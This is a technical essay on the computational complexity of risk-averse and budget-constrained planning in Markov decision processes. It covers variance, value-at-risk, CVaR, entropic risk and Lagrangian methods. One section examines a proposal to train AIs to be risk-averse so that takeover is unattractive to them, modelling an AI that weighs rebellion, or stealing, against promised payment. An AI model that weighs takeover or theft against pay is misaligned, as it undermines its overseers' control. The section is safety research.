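When the variance limit is above zero, randomizing can raise the average reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of an agent with a variance limit of 1/2 that chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A deterministic agent has to take the sure 0, but an agent that takes the gamble a quarter of the time earns 1/4 on average with a variance of 7/16. The problem is still NP-hard for randomized policies, because a general planner must also handle a limit of zero.

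The difficulty of planning depends on what the policy can observe. If the agent keeps track of its reward so far and all rewards are whole numbers, the planner can add the running total to the state, as in a knapsack table. E[W] and E[W²] are then both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so a linear program can find a randomized policy that minimizes variance for a given mean. The running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards, so this version is only weakly NP-hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis found an approximation algorithm with a similar running time for maximizing the mean under a variance limit, but left open whether an exact algorithm with such a running time exists.

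Planning is harder when the policy sees only the current state and the step number. Finding the best such policy is strongly NP-hard, even if it may randomize. The proof uses 3-satisfiability, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅". A run either stops immediately with a total of 0 or lands on a random clause. There the agent picks one of the three variables, gains 1 if the variable appears without a "not" or loses 1 if it appears with one, and moves to a state for that variable. In that state, it must again gain or lose 1.

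To end with a total of 0, the agent has to cancel the reward from its first step. A policy that depends only on the variable's state must make the same choice whichever clause the run came from, and that choice acts as the variable's truth value. No reward in this task is larger than 1, so measuring rewards in coarser units does not help. But the task would be trivial for an agent that remembered its total so far, because it could lose 1 when ahead and gain 1 when behind.

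Few designers would choose variance as a safety measure, because it penalises returns that are higher than expected as much as those that are lower. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent penalised for variance may deliberately seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards, to bring its total back towards the average. They still consider variance important in finance, and in manufacturing, where a firm may want its components to be alike.

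### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) at a level α, such as 5%, is the outcome that separates the worst α of cases from the rest:

VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

For the robot's day, the 5% value-at-risk is $50, because the probability of earning nothing is only 2% but the probability of earning $50 or less is 10%. Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the worst cases are. If the robot lost a million dollars on 2% of days instead of earning nothing, its value-at-risk would still be $50.

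A policy's value-at-risk is above x exactly when the probability of earning x or less is below α. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use this equivalence to maximise value-at-risk by searching over targets. For each target, the planner minimises the probability of earning that much or less, then raises or lowers the target. Each fixed target gives a chance constraint, so the PSPACE-hardness that Haase and Kiefer proved for travel budgets applies here too. For non-negative total rewards, known methods take exponential time and the best policies can need exponential memory, according to earlier results summarised in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* by Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023).

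Xia and Pan also study systems that run indefinitely, such as a small power grid, where the operator cares about the reward at a typical moment. The probability of a low reward is then the fraction of steps on which the reward is low, so the planner can assign a penalty of one to each such step and solve an ordinary MDP. Value-at-risk is therefore easy to handle when it applies to individual rewards but hard when it applies to their sum.

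### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) takes account of how bad the worst cases are by averaging them. For a level p, with v standing for the value-at-risk at that level,

CVaR_p(X) = (1/p) · [ P(X < v) · E[X given X < v] + (p − P(X < v)) · v ]

The second term is needed when many cases share the outcome v and only some of them belong to the worst p. For the robot's day, the worst 5% consists of a 2% chance of $0 and a 3% chance of $50, so the CVaR is 0.03 × 50 / 0.05 = $30. If the $0 were instead a loss of a million dollars, the CVaR would be about −$400,000.

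Planning with CVaR stays easy for some tasks. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, solve two of them in polynomial time. In the first, weighted reachability, an agent receives a single reward that depends on which target state it reaches first. In the second, mean payoff, the agent's total outcome is its long-run average reward per step.

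In the method for a single payment, v must be one of the possible payments, so the planner can solve one linear program for each. Once v is fixed, the worst 5% consists of all runs that end below v and enough of those that end at v to make up 5%. Each program's variables are the expected number of times the agent uses each action and the probability of ending in each target state. One set of equations requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it. The requirement on CVaR then becomes one linear inequality, and the planner can also add a floor on expected reward. If CVaR is the only requirement, a deterministic policy without memory is enough.

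Planning becomes NP-hard when the agent must meet separate CVaR requirements for many quantities, such as money, energy and wear on each of its parts. This is because randomizing between two actions can give a lower CVaR than either action alone. In an example from Křetínský and Meggendorfer, one action pays 5 for certain, and another pays 10 with a probability of 90% and otherwise nothing. At a level of 20%, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, which is 5 for both actions. An agent that tosses a fair coin between them gets 0 in 5% of runs and 5 in half of them, so its CVaR is 3.75. An agent that needs a CVaR of 5 must therefore commit to one action. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use such forced choices to represent the true-or-false variables of a 3-satisfiability problem, with one quantity for each variable and one for each clause.

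This proof shows that planning is hard even when policies can be randomized, but it requires the number of quantities to grow with the problem. For any fixed number of quantities, the single-payment version can be solved in polynomial time, although the work increases quickly with that number. With 100 possible payments and three quantities, the planner may have to try a million combinations of guesses.

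Most robots and software agents collect rewards and losses throughout a run, and for the CVaR of their sum no comparably fast method is known. An equivalent formula shows what goes wrong:

CVaR_p(X) = max over v of [ v − (1/p) · E[max(v − X, 0)] ]

For a fixed v, the planner has to minimise the expected shortfall below v. How much a future dollar reduces the shortfall depends on what the agent has already earned, so the state must include the running total. If rewards are whole dollars and the number of steps is fixed, the planner can fill in a table for each possible v, as in a knapsack problem. If the rewards have many digits, the table may become exponentially large. According to Baier and colleagues, the known methods for non-negative total rewards take exponential time, and the best policies can require exponential memory.

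The dependence on past earnings can also make an agent gamble after a loss, which is odd for a measure meant to prevent disasters. Suppose a designer judges an agent by its CVaR, here the average result of its worst 10% of runs, and the agent has a 10% chance of losing $100 in the first step. It can then take or decline a gamble with an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. An agent that faced only this gamble would decline it, because its CVaR is −$20. After the $100 loss, however, the run already belongs to the worst 10%, and the agent accepts the gamble because it raises the average of those runs from −$100 to −$95. Baier and colleagues describe this pattern as recklessness after a series of misfortunes.

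In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead of past earnings. The risk level is the fraction of worst cases that still matters from this point on. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover its range with a grid more easily than the range of a running total, which has no natural limit. Several later algorithms used the idea, but in 2023 Hau and colleagues presented MDPs in which it leads to suboptimal policies.

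Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failures. The method's computed value for a policy can be higher than the policy's true CVaR, so the planner may prefer a policy that only looks safe. They also describe an MDP in which no single policy based on the state and risk level is optimal for every starting risk level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level needed. That result rules out one shortcut but doesn't prove that every method must be slow.

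### Entropic risk and the disappearing past

Entropic risk gives bad outcomes extra weight by means of an exponential function:

ERisk_γ(X) = −(1/γ) · ln E[e^(−γX)]

The positive number γ sets the degree of risk aversion. Despite its name, the result is a value that the agent tries to maximize. Consider an even chance of $100 or nothing, with γ = 0.01. The two outcomes become e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁰ = 1, and their average is 0.684. The agent values the gamble at −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38, so it prefers a sure $40 even though the gamble pays $50 on average. With γ = 0.001, the gamble would be worth $48.75, and the agent would choose it over the sure $40.

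When γ is small, entropic risk is close to E[X] − (γ/2) · Var(X). For the gamble, this gives 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, close to the exact value. Maximising entropic risk is thus similar to maximising reward with a penalty on variance, but it counts bad surprises more than good ones and is a much easier planning problem.

To see why, suppose that the agent has already earned c and will earn a further random amount Y. Since the exponential of a sum is a product,

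E[e^(−γ(c + Y))] = e^(−γc) · E[e^(−γY)]

The agent tries to minimize this number. Past earnings of c multiply it by e^(−γc) whatever the agent does next, so they don't change which action is best. An agent with γ = 0.01 prefers the sure $40 whether it has already earned nothing or a million dollars.

Other forms of risk aversion generally lack this property. Someone who has nothing, and whose utility is the square root of their wealth, prefers the sure $40, because √40 ≈ 6.3 while the gamble has an expected utility of 5. The same person with $1,000 takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 32.39, compared with 32.25 for the sure payment. A planner for this person needs to know their wealth at every step. Mannor and Tsitsiklis name exponential utility as one of the few cases in which the planner doesn't need this information.

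Backward induction therefore works with only a small change. Let U_h(s) be the smallest achievable expected value of e^(−γ × reward from step h onwards), starting in state s. Splitting off the first reward gives

U_h(s) = min over a of e^(−γ·r(s, a)) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · U_{h+1}(s′)

with U equal to 1 after the last step. Converting back with V = −(1/γ) · ln U gives

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/γ) · ln Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · e^(−γ·V_{h+1}(s′)) ]

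This is the Bellman recursion with the average over next states replaced by its entropic counterpart. The running time is still of order H·S²·A. In the example with 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, the change adds about a million exponentials and logarithms to a billion other operations. Randomizing between two plans can't improve on the better one, because the expected exponential of the mixture lies between those of the two plans.

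Baier and colleagues extend the result to runs of unlimited length with non-negative rewards. They prove that some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even in games against an opponent. In their proof, they imagine that each time the agent earns a reward r, the run survives with probability e^(−γr) and otherwise ends. With γ = 0.01, a reward of $100 leaves a 37% chance of survival. The probability that a run survives until no more rewards are available then equals E[e^(−γX)]. The agent therefore has to minimise the probability of reaching certain states, which is a standard planning problem.

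Baier and colleagues can approximate the best value of an MDP in time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits of accuracy, and the size of the rewards relative to 1/γ. The bound depends on the rewards' numerical size rather than their number of digits, so very large rewards could still slow the computation. Deciding exactly whether the best value reaches a given threshold is harder, because the values are often irrational. For example, if exponentials use base 2 and γ = 1, a fair toss for 0 or 1 is worth log₂(4/3). For general rational inputs, the best upper bound in their paper is polynomial space, and for base e they can show that an algorithm exists only by assuming an unproved conjecture in number theory. These difficulties concern comparing nearly equal numbers, and a robot's owner would not care which of two plans is better if their values differ only in the thirtieth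 decimal place.

The cancellation depends on every reward having the same weight. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by βᵗ, which has the same effect as lowering γ over time. With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.01, the gamble for $100 or nothing is worth about $38 now but about $46 ten steps later, measured in dollars paid at that step. The agent would therefore choose the sure $40 over the gamble now but turn it down ten steps later. Baier and colleagues note that the best policies under discounting are not always memoryless. If the number of steps is fixed, this is a minor complication, since the agent needs to know what step it is on but still doesn't need to know its earnings.

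Past earnings also stop cancelling out if a designer asks for the highest expected reward subject to a floor on entropic risk. The objective is then a weighted combination of E[X] and E[e^(−γX)], and past earnings multiply only the second term, so the agent's best next action again depends on how much it has earned.

### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Entropic risk is also the form of risk aversion in a recent proposal for AI safety. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that companies train AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with respect to resources such as money and computing power. An AI with this attitude values a wealth of w at

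u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

and maximises expected utility. Because E[u(w)] = 1 − E[e^(−αw)], the AI ranks gambles exactly as entropic risk does with γ = α. At α = 0.01, it prefers $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is the report's own first example.

Making an AI risk-averse is meant to make rebellion unattractive to it if its goals differ from its developers'. Forethought suggests paying AIs for their work and letting them spend the money largely as they like, so that they would have something to lose by rebelling. If an AI were risk-neutral and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. A risk-averse AI would accept much less.

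Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, and that the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. However large the prize for rebelling, its utility is below 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is less than 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This reaches 0.5 when e^(−0.01x) = 1/51, or x = 100 × ln 51, which is just over $393. Forethought puts the required offer at about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI thought there was a 90% chance of being paid, about $81 would be enough. If it thought payment was no more likely than a successful rebellion, and the prize were large enough, no payment would be enough.

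The exact degree of risk aversion matters little within a wide range. At α = 0.000001, the offer rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable system. But an AI that is too risk-averse may prefer to steal a small sum with near certainty. At α = 0.1, it prefers a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

Forethought gives four reasons for choosing CARA over other kinds of risk aversion. First, its utility has an upper limit, so no prize is large enough to outweigh every safe offer. Second, an AI with CARA does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. Third, trainers can tell whether a choice between gambles is correct without knowing how much wealth the AI believes it has or expects to receive. Fourth, an AI should keep this attitude on reflection. CARA satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, and an agent with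 CARA that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole set, so the chance to repeat a gamble many times gives it no reason to become risk-neutral.

None of these reasons concerns how hard planning is, but the second and third follow from the same cancellation that makes planning with entropic risk easy. Past wealth scales the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so it affects neither the AI's choice nor a trainer's check of that choice. Under constant relative risk aversion, one of the alternatives that Forethought rejects, choices would depend on wealth, and the planner would have to keep track of it. Forethought's definition of wealth complicates this because it includes the present value of future payments. If the AI evaluates all the payments of its career from a fixed starting date, discounting makes its best policy depend on the current date.

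Forethought acknowledges that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable in general, and that real AIs can only approximate CARA. This doesn't support the first premise, because the intractability applies to risk-neutral agents as well, since maximising expected wealth is a special case of maximising expected utility. Forethought expects even a loose approximation to be useful, provided that the AI usually prefers a high chance of a modest salary to a lower chance of takeover. Such an AI could still be less useful to its employer than a risk-neutral one, even if it plans just as quickly.

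### Where the first premise holds

The first premise, that risk aversion makes planning hard, is true for some risk measures and false for others. For value-at-risk and CVaR, it depends on what the measure is applied to.

| Risk measure | Applied to | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Total reward, policies that track past reward | NP-hard; weakly so for randomized policies with a stated mean |
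| Variance | Total reward, policies that see only the state and step | Strongly NP-hard |
| Value-at-risk | Total reward | PSPACE-hard |
| Value-at-risk | Reward at a typical moment in the long run | A series of ordinary MDPs |
| CVaR | One final payment or long-run average | Polynomial, by linear programming |
| CVaR | Many final payments or long-run averages at once | NP-hard |
| CVaR | Total reward | Known methods take exponential time and memory |
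| Entropic risk, or CARA | Total reward | Approximation in time polynomial in model size and reward magnitude |

An agent can therefore be risk-averse about its total reward without much extra computation, as long as its designer can choose entropic risk. Adding a strict budget would make planning hard again. In the nuclear plant, where nothing is random, the entropic value of each deterministic plan equals its reward, so the inspection robot would face the same knapsack problem as before.

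Designers do not always have that freedom. Xia and Pan note that value-at-risk is central to the Basel Accord on bank capital, and Godbout and Durand describe CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation. Entropic risk can't directly replace either measure, because a high entropic value doesn't establish what happens in the worst 5% of cases. A bank that must plan many steps ahead under a rule about the worst 5% of its total returns has to either solve one of the hard problems in the table or find a good enough plan and check that it complies.

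## Randomized policies and Lagrangian relaxation

The second premise is that planning stays hard under any relaxation a designer would accept. A common reply is that the designer can limit the average cost, rather than the cost of every run, and let the agent randomize its choices. Planning then takes polynomial time for any number of budgets. With a single budget, it takes roughly twenty times as much computation as planning without one, however many states the task has. This reply works well for designers who care about averages, but it helps much less when every run must stay within the budget.

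### Planning by visit frequencies

Backward induction has trouble with a shared budget because it settles the last step before the first. A linear program settles all the steps together. Its variables are the probabilities x_h(s, a) that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupation measure. The expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of them, so the planning problem is to maximise

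Σ x_h(s, a) · r(s, a)

over all steps, states and actions, subject to

- Σ x_h(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d
- Σ_a x_1(s, a) = ρ(s) for every state s
- Σ_a x_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · x_h(s, a) for every state s′ and every step h before the last
- x_h(s, a) ≥ 0 for every step, state and action

Here c(s, a) is the cost of an action, d is the budget, and ρ(s) is the probability that a run starts in state s. The first condition enforces the budget. The two equations require the agent to act in each state exactly as often as it arrives there. For tasks without a last step, Kushwaha and colleagues give a version in which later visits count for less.

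For the robot with one delivery, let f be the probability of taking the fast route. The program maximises 10f + 4(1 − f) subject to 0.3f ≤ 0.1. The solution is f = 1/3, which earns 6 on average.

The program can also handle the robot with two deliveries and a weak battery. Let f be the probability of taking the fast route on the first trip and g the probability of taking it on the second. Because a fast first trip leaves the battery low half the time, g can be at most 1 − f/2. The expected reward is 8 + 6(f + g) and the expected cost is 0.3(f + g). A budget of 0.3 for the day limits f + g to 1, so the highest expected reward is 14, compared with 17 without a budget. The program chooses f and g together because both appear in the budget constraint, though here it makes no difference which trip is fast.

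For a task with 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has a million variables and 100,000 equations. The budget, its first condition, adds one inequality, and removing it leaves the program for unconstrained planning. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in November 2026. With such an algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve this program can depend only on the number of states, actions, steps and budgets, and not on how many digits the rewards, costs and probabilities have.

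The solution gives visit frequencies, and the agent needs a policy. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the conversion for agents that run indefinitely, and it works in the same way here. In each state, the agent chooses action a with probability

x_h(s, a) / Σ_a′ x_h(s, a′)

If the agent never reaches a state, the denominator is zero and any action will do.

### One lottery for each budget

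The best policy needs to choose at random in at most one combination of state and step, even in a task with 100,000 of them. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the conditions that variables can't be negative. The program above has one constraint for each combination of state and step, plus the budget. Every combination that the agent reaches needs at least one non-zero variable, because the agent has to act there. At most one combination can therefore have a second non-zero variable, which the agent needs in order to randomize between two actions.

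With a budget of 0.4, for example, the robot with two deliveries can earn 16. It takes the fast route first and, if the battery is still charged, takes it again with probability 2/3. It chooses at random only in that situation. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to the average of the worst rewards in the long run and also finds that one randomized state is enough.

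Each further budget allows one more non-zero variable. Equivalently, the agent can draw one of a few deterministic policies and follow it. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies suffices for J constraints on total cost, under mild conditions. Budgets that the best policy meets with room to spare don't add to this number. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves this for long-run averages, so an agent with ten budgets, only two of them tight, needs at most three policies.

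Forbidding even a little randomness can still hurt an agent's performance. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal as often as possible but must visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. The agent starts in one of two places with equal probability. From the first, it can keep trying for the checkpoint until it succeeds and then go to the goal. From the second, it can reach only one of the two. The best policy heads for the goal 20% of the time when it starts in the second place, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and visits the checkpoint with probability exactly 0.9. A deterministic agent must always choose the checkpoint from the second place, so it reaches the goal with probability only 0.5.

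The agent in this example also has to remember whether it has visited the checkpoint. Xuan and Wang add this information to the state and then solve a linear program, as in the method above.

### Replacing the budget with a penalty

A planner can also avoid the linear program by using Lagrangian relaxation. The designer drops the budget and deducts a penalty λ for each unit of cost, so the agent maximises the total of r(s, a) − λ·c(s, a). For a fixed λ this is an unconstrained MDP, which the planner can solve with its ordinary algorithm. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the method suits expected costs because the value of a sum of rewards and costs is the sum of their values, if both have the same discount factor.

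To find the right penalty, the planner adds back the value of the allowed cost, λd, and looks at

g(λ) = max over π of [ J(π) − λ·J_c(π) ] + λd

A policy that stays within the budget has J_c(π) ≤ d, so it contributes at least J(π) to this maximum. It follows that g(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget, whatever λ is. The lowest value of g is therefore the tightest such bound. For the robot with one delivery, the values are:

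| Penalty λ | Fast route after penalty | Slow route after penalty | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The lowest value is 6, at a penalty of 20. The best randomized policy also has a reward of 6, so the duality gap, the difference between the two, is zero. Kushwaha and colleagues attribute the general result for finite constrained MDPs to Altman. If the robot may use only deterministic policies, its best reward within the budget is 4 and the gap is 2.

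The penalty of 20 is also the rate at which the robot's reward rises with the budget. If the operator raises the budget from 0.1 to 0.11, the robot earns 0.2 more.

However, no penalty makes the planner prefer a mixture that takes the fast route one time in three. At a penalty of 19.99 the robot always takes the fast route, and at 20.01 it always takes the slow one. At 20 the two routes tie, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the budget, so the penalty doesn't determine how often to take each route.

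The planner can recover this proportion by finding the policies on either side of the tie. In the example, the penalty can't need to be above 60, because the slow route alone makes g(λ) at least 4 + 0.1λ, which is more than g(0) = 10 from there on. The planner first tries 30, gets the slow route, and concludes that the right penalty is lower. It then tries 15, gets the fast route, and looks higher. After 20 such halvings, the remaining range is narrower than 0.0001. The planner keeps the latest policy from each side, with costs of 0.3 and 0, and draws the costlier one with probability

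(d − 0) / (0.3 − 0) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

The mixture uses the budget exactly. In general, its reward falls short of the optimum by at most the width of the remaining range times the over-budget policy's excess. For the robot, that bound is about 0.00001, and the actual loss is zero.

*Goal-oriented Policies for Cost of Actuation Error Minimization in Wireless Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses this combination of halving and mixing for a wireless control problem. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves for a similar problem that the two policies can be chosen so that they differ in at most one state. The agent then needs to randomize only in that state. If it can visit the state more than once in a run, the right probability for choosing between the two actions at each visit can differ from the right probability for choosing one policy at the start.

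Twenty halvings require twenty rounds of ordinary planning, each followed by a faster calculation of the policy's cost. For the task with 1,000 states, this takes about 22 billion operations instead of one billion, which a laptop can do in a minute or two. A factor of 22 could matter to an agent that already plans at the limit of its hardware, but the factor does not grow with the number of states. It grows only slowly with the precision the designer wants, since each extra halving doubles the precision. With several budgets, the planner has to search over several penalties at once, so the linear program may be more convenient.

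### Tuning the penalty while learning

Many agents don't know the transition probabilities, so they can't compute the best policy for each penalty. A learning agent can instead improve its policy by trial and error while it adjusts the penalty. After each round, it measures its average cost J_c and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + β·(J_c − d))

where β is a step size. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when the agent has cost to spare. Methods of this kind are called primal-dual, after the names that optimisation theorists give to the original problem and the search over penalties.

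Suppose the delivery robot starts with a penalty of 0.5 and a step size of 10, and always takes the route that is best under the current penalty. The fast route is best at first, but it exceeds the budget by 0.2, so the penalty rises by 2 each round. After ten rounds the penalty reaches 20.5 and the robot switches to the slow route. The penalty then falls by 1 per round, to 19.5, and the robot switches back. From then on it repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones.

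The cycle shows how penalty methods can oscillate. In each round the robot's cost is either three times the budget or zero, so an operator who stops training at an arbitrary moment gets a policy that either exceeds the budget or leaves it unused. A smaller step size would make the penalty swing less, but the robot would still switch between routes. On average, though, the robot takes the fast route in one round out of three, which is the optimal proportion. An operator can therefore keep the policies from the whole cycle and draw one at random for each delivery.

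In the example, the robot also overspends for ten rounds before its first switch. If it started with a penalty of 60, it would stay within the budget but take the slow route for 40 rounds before trying the fast one. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the same dilemma in their survey (current version April 2026). An agent may violate its constraints during training if the penalty is too small, and may learn too slowly if the penalty starts too large. They add that the basic method doesn't guarantee that the agent meets its constraints until training has converged.

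Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep each intermediate policy safe. In every round it looks for the best small change to the policy that an approximate calculation predicts will stay within the budget. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, the new policy's cost is then at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the change, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. This guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140, although an agent that incurred a cost of 1 at every step would have a total discounted cost of only 100.

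Stronger guarantees exist, mostly for methods that few practitioners use. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by interacting with their environment under an expected-cost constraint. They report no theoretical guarantee of safety or near-optimality for 12 of them, including Constrained Policy Optimization and the most widely used penalty methods. The other six have both guarantees after convergence, but only one also guarantees safety during training.

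More recent work has tried to improve the cost estimates and use data better. Kushwaha and colleagues report that Chirra and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier to recognise unsafe actions in environments where cost is hard to estimate. Kushwaha and colleagues also mention a constrained version of TD3 by Yang and colleagues (2025). TD3 is a learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. It trains deterministic policies, so an agent trained with it could not choose randomly between the two routes.

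These difficulties do put safe agents at a disadvantage, because an unconstrained learner has no penalty to tune. But they are not evidence that planning is computationally hard, since the robot's learning algorithm oscillates even though its planning problem has two actions and an exact solution.

### Runs that exceed the budget

The nuclear inspection robot, whose electronics fail above a dose of 50, shows what an average budget leaves out. With a penalty of 4 per unit of dose, its three rooms are worth 60 − 40 = 20, 100 − 80 = 20 and 120 − 120 = 0. The third room is on the borderline, and

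g(4) = 20 + 20 + 0 + 4 × 50 = 240

This equals the reward of the best randomized policy, which gives an average dose of 50 but a dose of 60 on two runs out of three. The relaxation solves the problem by allowing doses of 60, which the operator wanted to prevent.

The search over penalties also misses the best plan that never exceeds the limit, which is to enter the second and third rooms for a reward of 220. The planner skips the first room only if the penalty is at least 6 and enters the third only if it is at most 4, so no penalty produces this plan. With a penalty just below 4, the planner enters all three rooms and exceeds the limit. With a penalty just above 4, it enters only the first two, for a reward of 160. If the operator insists on a plan that never exceeds the limit and uses the one the penalty method finds, the robot loses 60 of the available 220.

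The loss would be smaller if each room were a small part of the job. Only one room is borderline, so the robot can skip it and stay within its limit on every run. With 1,000 rooms of similar value, skipping one would sacrifice very little of the total value. This assumes that the doses are fixed. If they are random, even a policy without lotteries can exceed the limit on some runs.

Randomizing therefore doesn't make almost-sure constraints, anytime constraints, or chance constraints on a total cost any easier. But some chance constraints were never hard in this way, such as those that limit the probability that the agent ever leaves a fixed set of safe states. Many safety rules take this form, for example a limit on the probability that a drone ever enters restricted airspace.

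*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) solves problems of this kind by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the agent leaves the safe set, so its expected final value is the probability that the whole run is safe. The planner can then reward the agent for finishing with the bit at 1, find the right reward size by bisection, and mix two deterministic policies. In an MDP whose states are listed explicitly, the extra bit only doubles the work. For Haase and Kiefer's travel budgets, the planner has to track a running total instead of one bit.

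Schmid and colleagues warn that the best policies can be "controversial" because, when every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the agent may choose actions that are likely to violate safety. Once the agent has left the safe set, the bit can't return to 1, so the agent has no further reason to be careful in that run.

Other researchers replace the probability of entering an unsafe state with the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues explain. This number is at least as large as the probability, so keeping it below 0.05 also keeps the probability below 5%. But the substitute can be much too strict. If a drone enters restricted airspace on 1% of its flights and stays there for 20 steps each time, the expected number of unsafe steps per flight is 0.2. The designer would have to reject this policy, although the drone enters restricted airspace only a fifth as often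 as the 5% limit allows.

### When random choices are unwelcome

Even where an average budget is appropriate, an operator may not want a vehicle to behave at random. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, which is a problem because other drivers need to predict what it will do. This objection depends on when the car makes the random choice. It can choose randomly between two deterministic plans before it leaves the garage, then follow the chosen plan for the whole trip. The operator can record the choice so that engineers can reproduce the car's behaviour exactly.

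For tasks that go on indefinitely, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* shows that a single random draw at the beginning is enough if the agent can get from any state to any other. In a fleet of 3,000 delivery robots, about 1,000 would then always take the fast route and the rest the slow one. The fleet would meet the limit on average, but people who live near a fast robot would face three times the permitted accident cost every day.

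A fixed rotation avoids this. If a robot takes the fast route on every third delivery, its average cost is 0.1 per delivery without any randomization. A vehicle may also have intermediate options, such as driving at a moderate speed, that serve the same purpose as a mixture. Neither approach is possible for a task that happens only once and offers just two options. The designer then has to look for a deterministic policy, and McMahan's algorithms can find approximately optimal ones in polynomial time for many kinds of constraint.

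The difference between deterministic and randomized planning also appears outside safety. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, study people whose preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose that someone compares three dice by which is more likely to show the higher number:

| Die | Faces | Beats | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
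| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | B | 25/36 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 | C | 21/36 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | A | 21/36 |

Whichever die this person picks, another die beats it. If they instead pick at random, with probability 3/13 for A, 3/13 for B and 7/13 for C, no die is more likely to beat theirs than to lose to it.

In a decision tree with many steps, finding the best deterministic plan for such preferences is NP-hard, while finding the best randomized plan takes polynomial time. For any given plan, the planner can find the strongest rival plan by ordinary backward induction. If plans can be randomized, this calculation fits into a linear program of moderate size. Gilbert and Spanjaard study both cases because a decision maker may refuse a lottery between plans. Their problem has no cost budget, so their results don't apply directly to safe agents, but it is another case in which banning random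 choices makes planning hard.

### A limit that must hold after every history

An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost only as calculated from the start of a run. A policy can meet it and still lead the agent into situations where the remaining risk is unacceptable, because safer runs bring the average down. A robot that has just entered a narrow passage full of people should keep the risk low from that point, whatever the average was at the start.

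Gan and Mandal's *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, from November 2026, studies this stricter requirement. After every possible sequence of events, the expected discounted cost from then on must stay below a limit that depends on the current state. For an agent that sees only its current state, this problem stays NP-hard to approximate even with randomization.

Giving the agent a memory makes the problem tractable. Suppose a robot starts at a school or a depot with equal probability, then reaches the same crossing from either place. A shortcut there earns 1 and has a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 at the school and 1 at both the depot and the crossing. A robot without memory can never take the shortcut, because it might have come from the school. A robot that remembers where it started can take the shortcut after leaving the depot. With a discount factor of 0.9,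 it earns 0.45 on average, while the robot without memory earns nothing.

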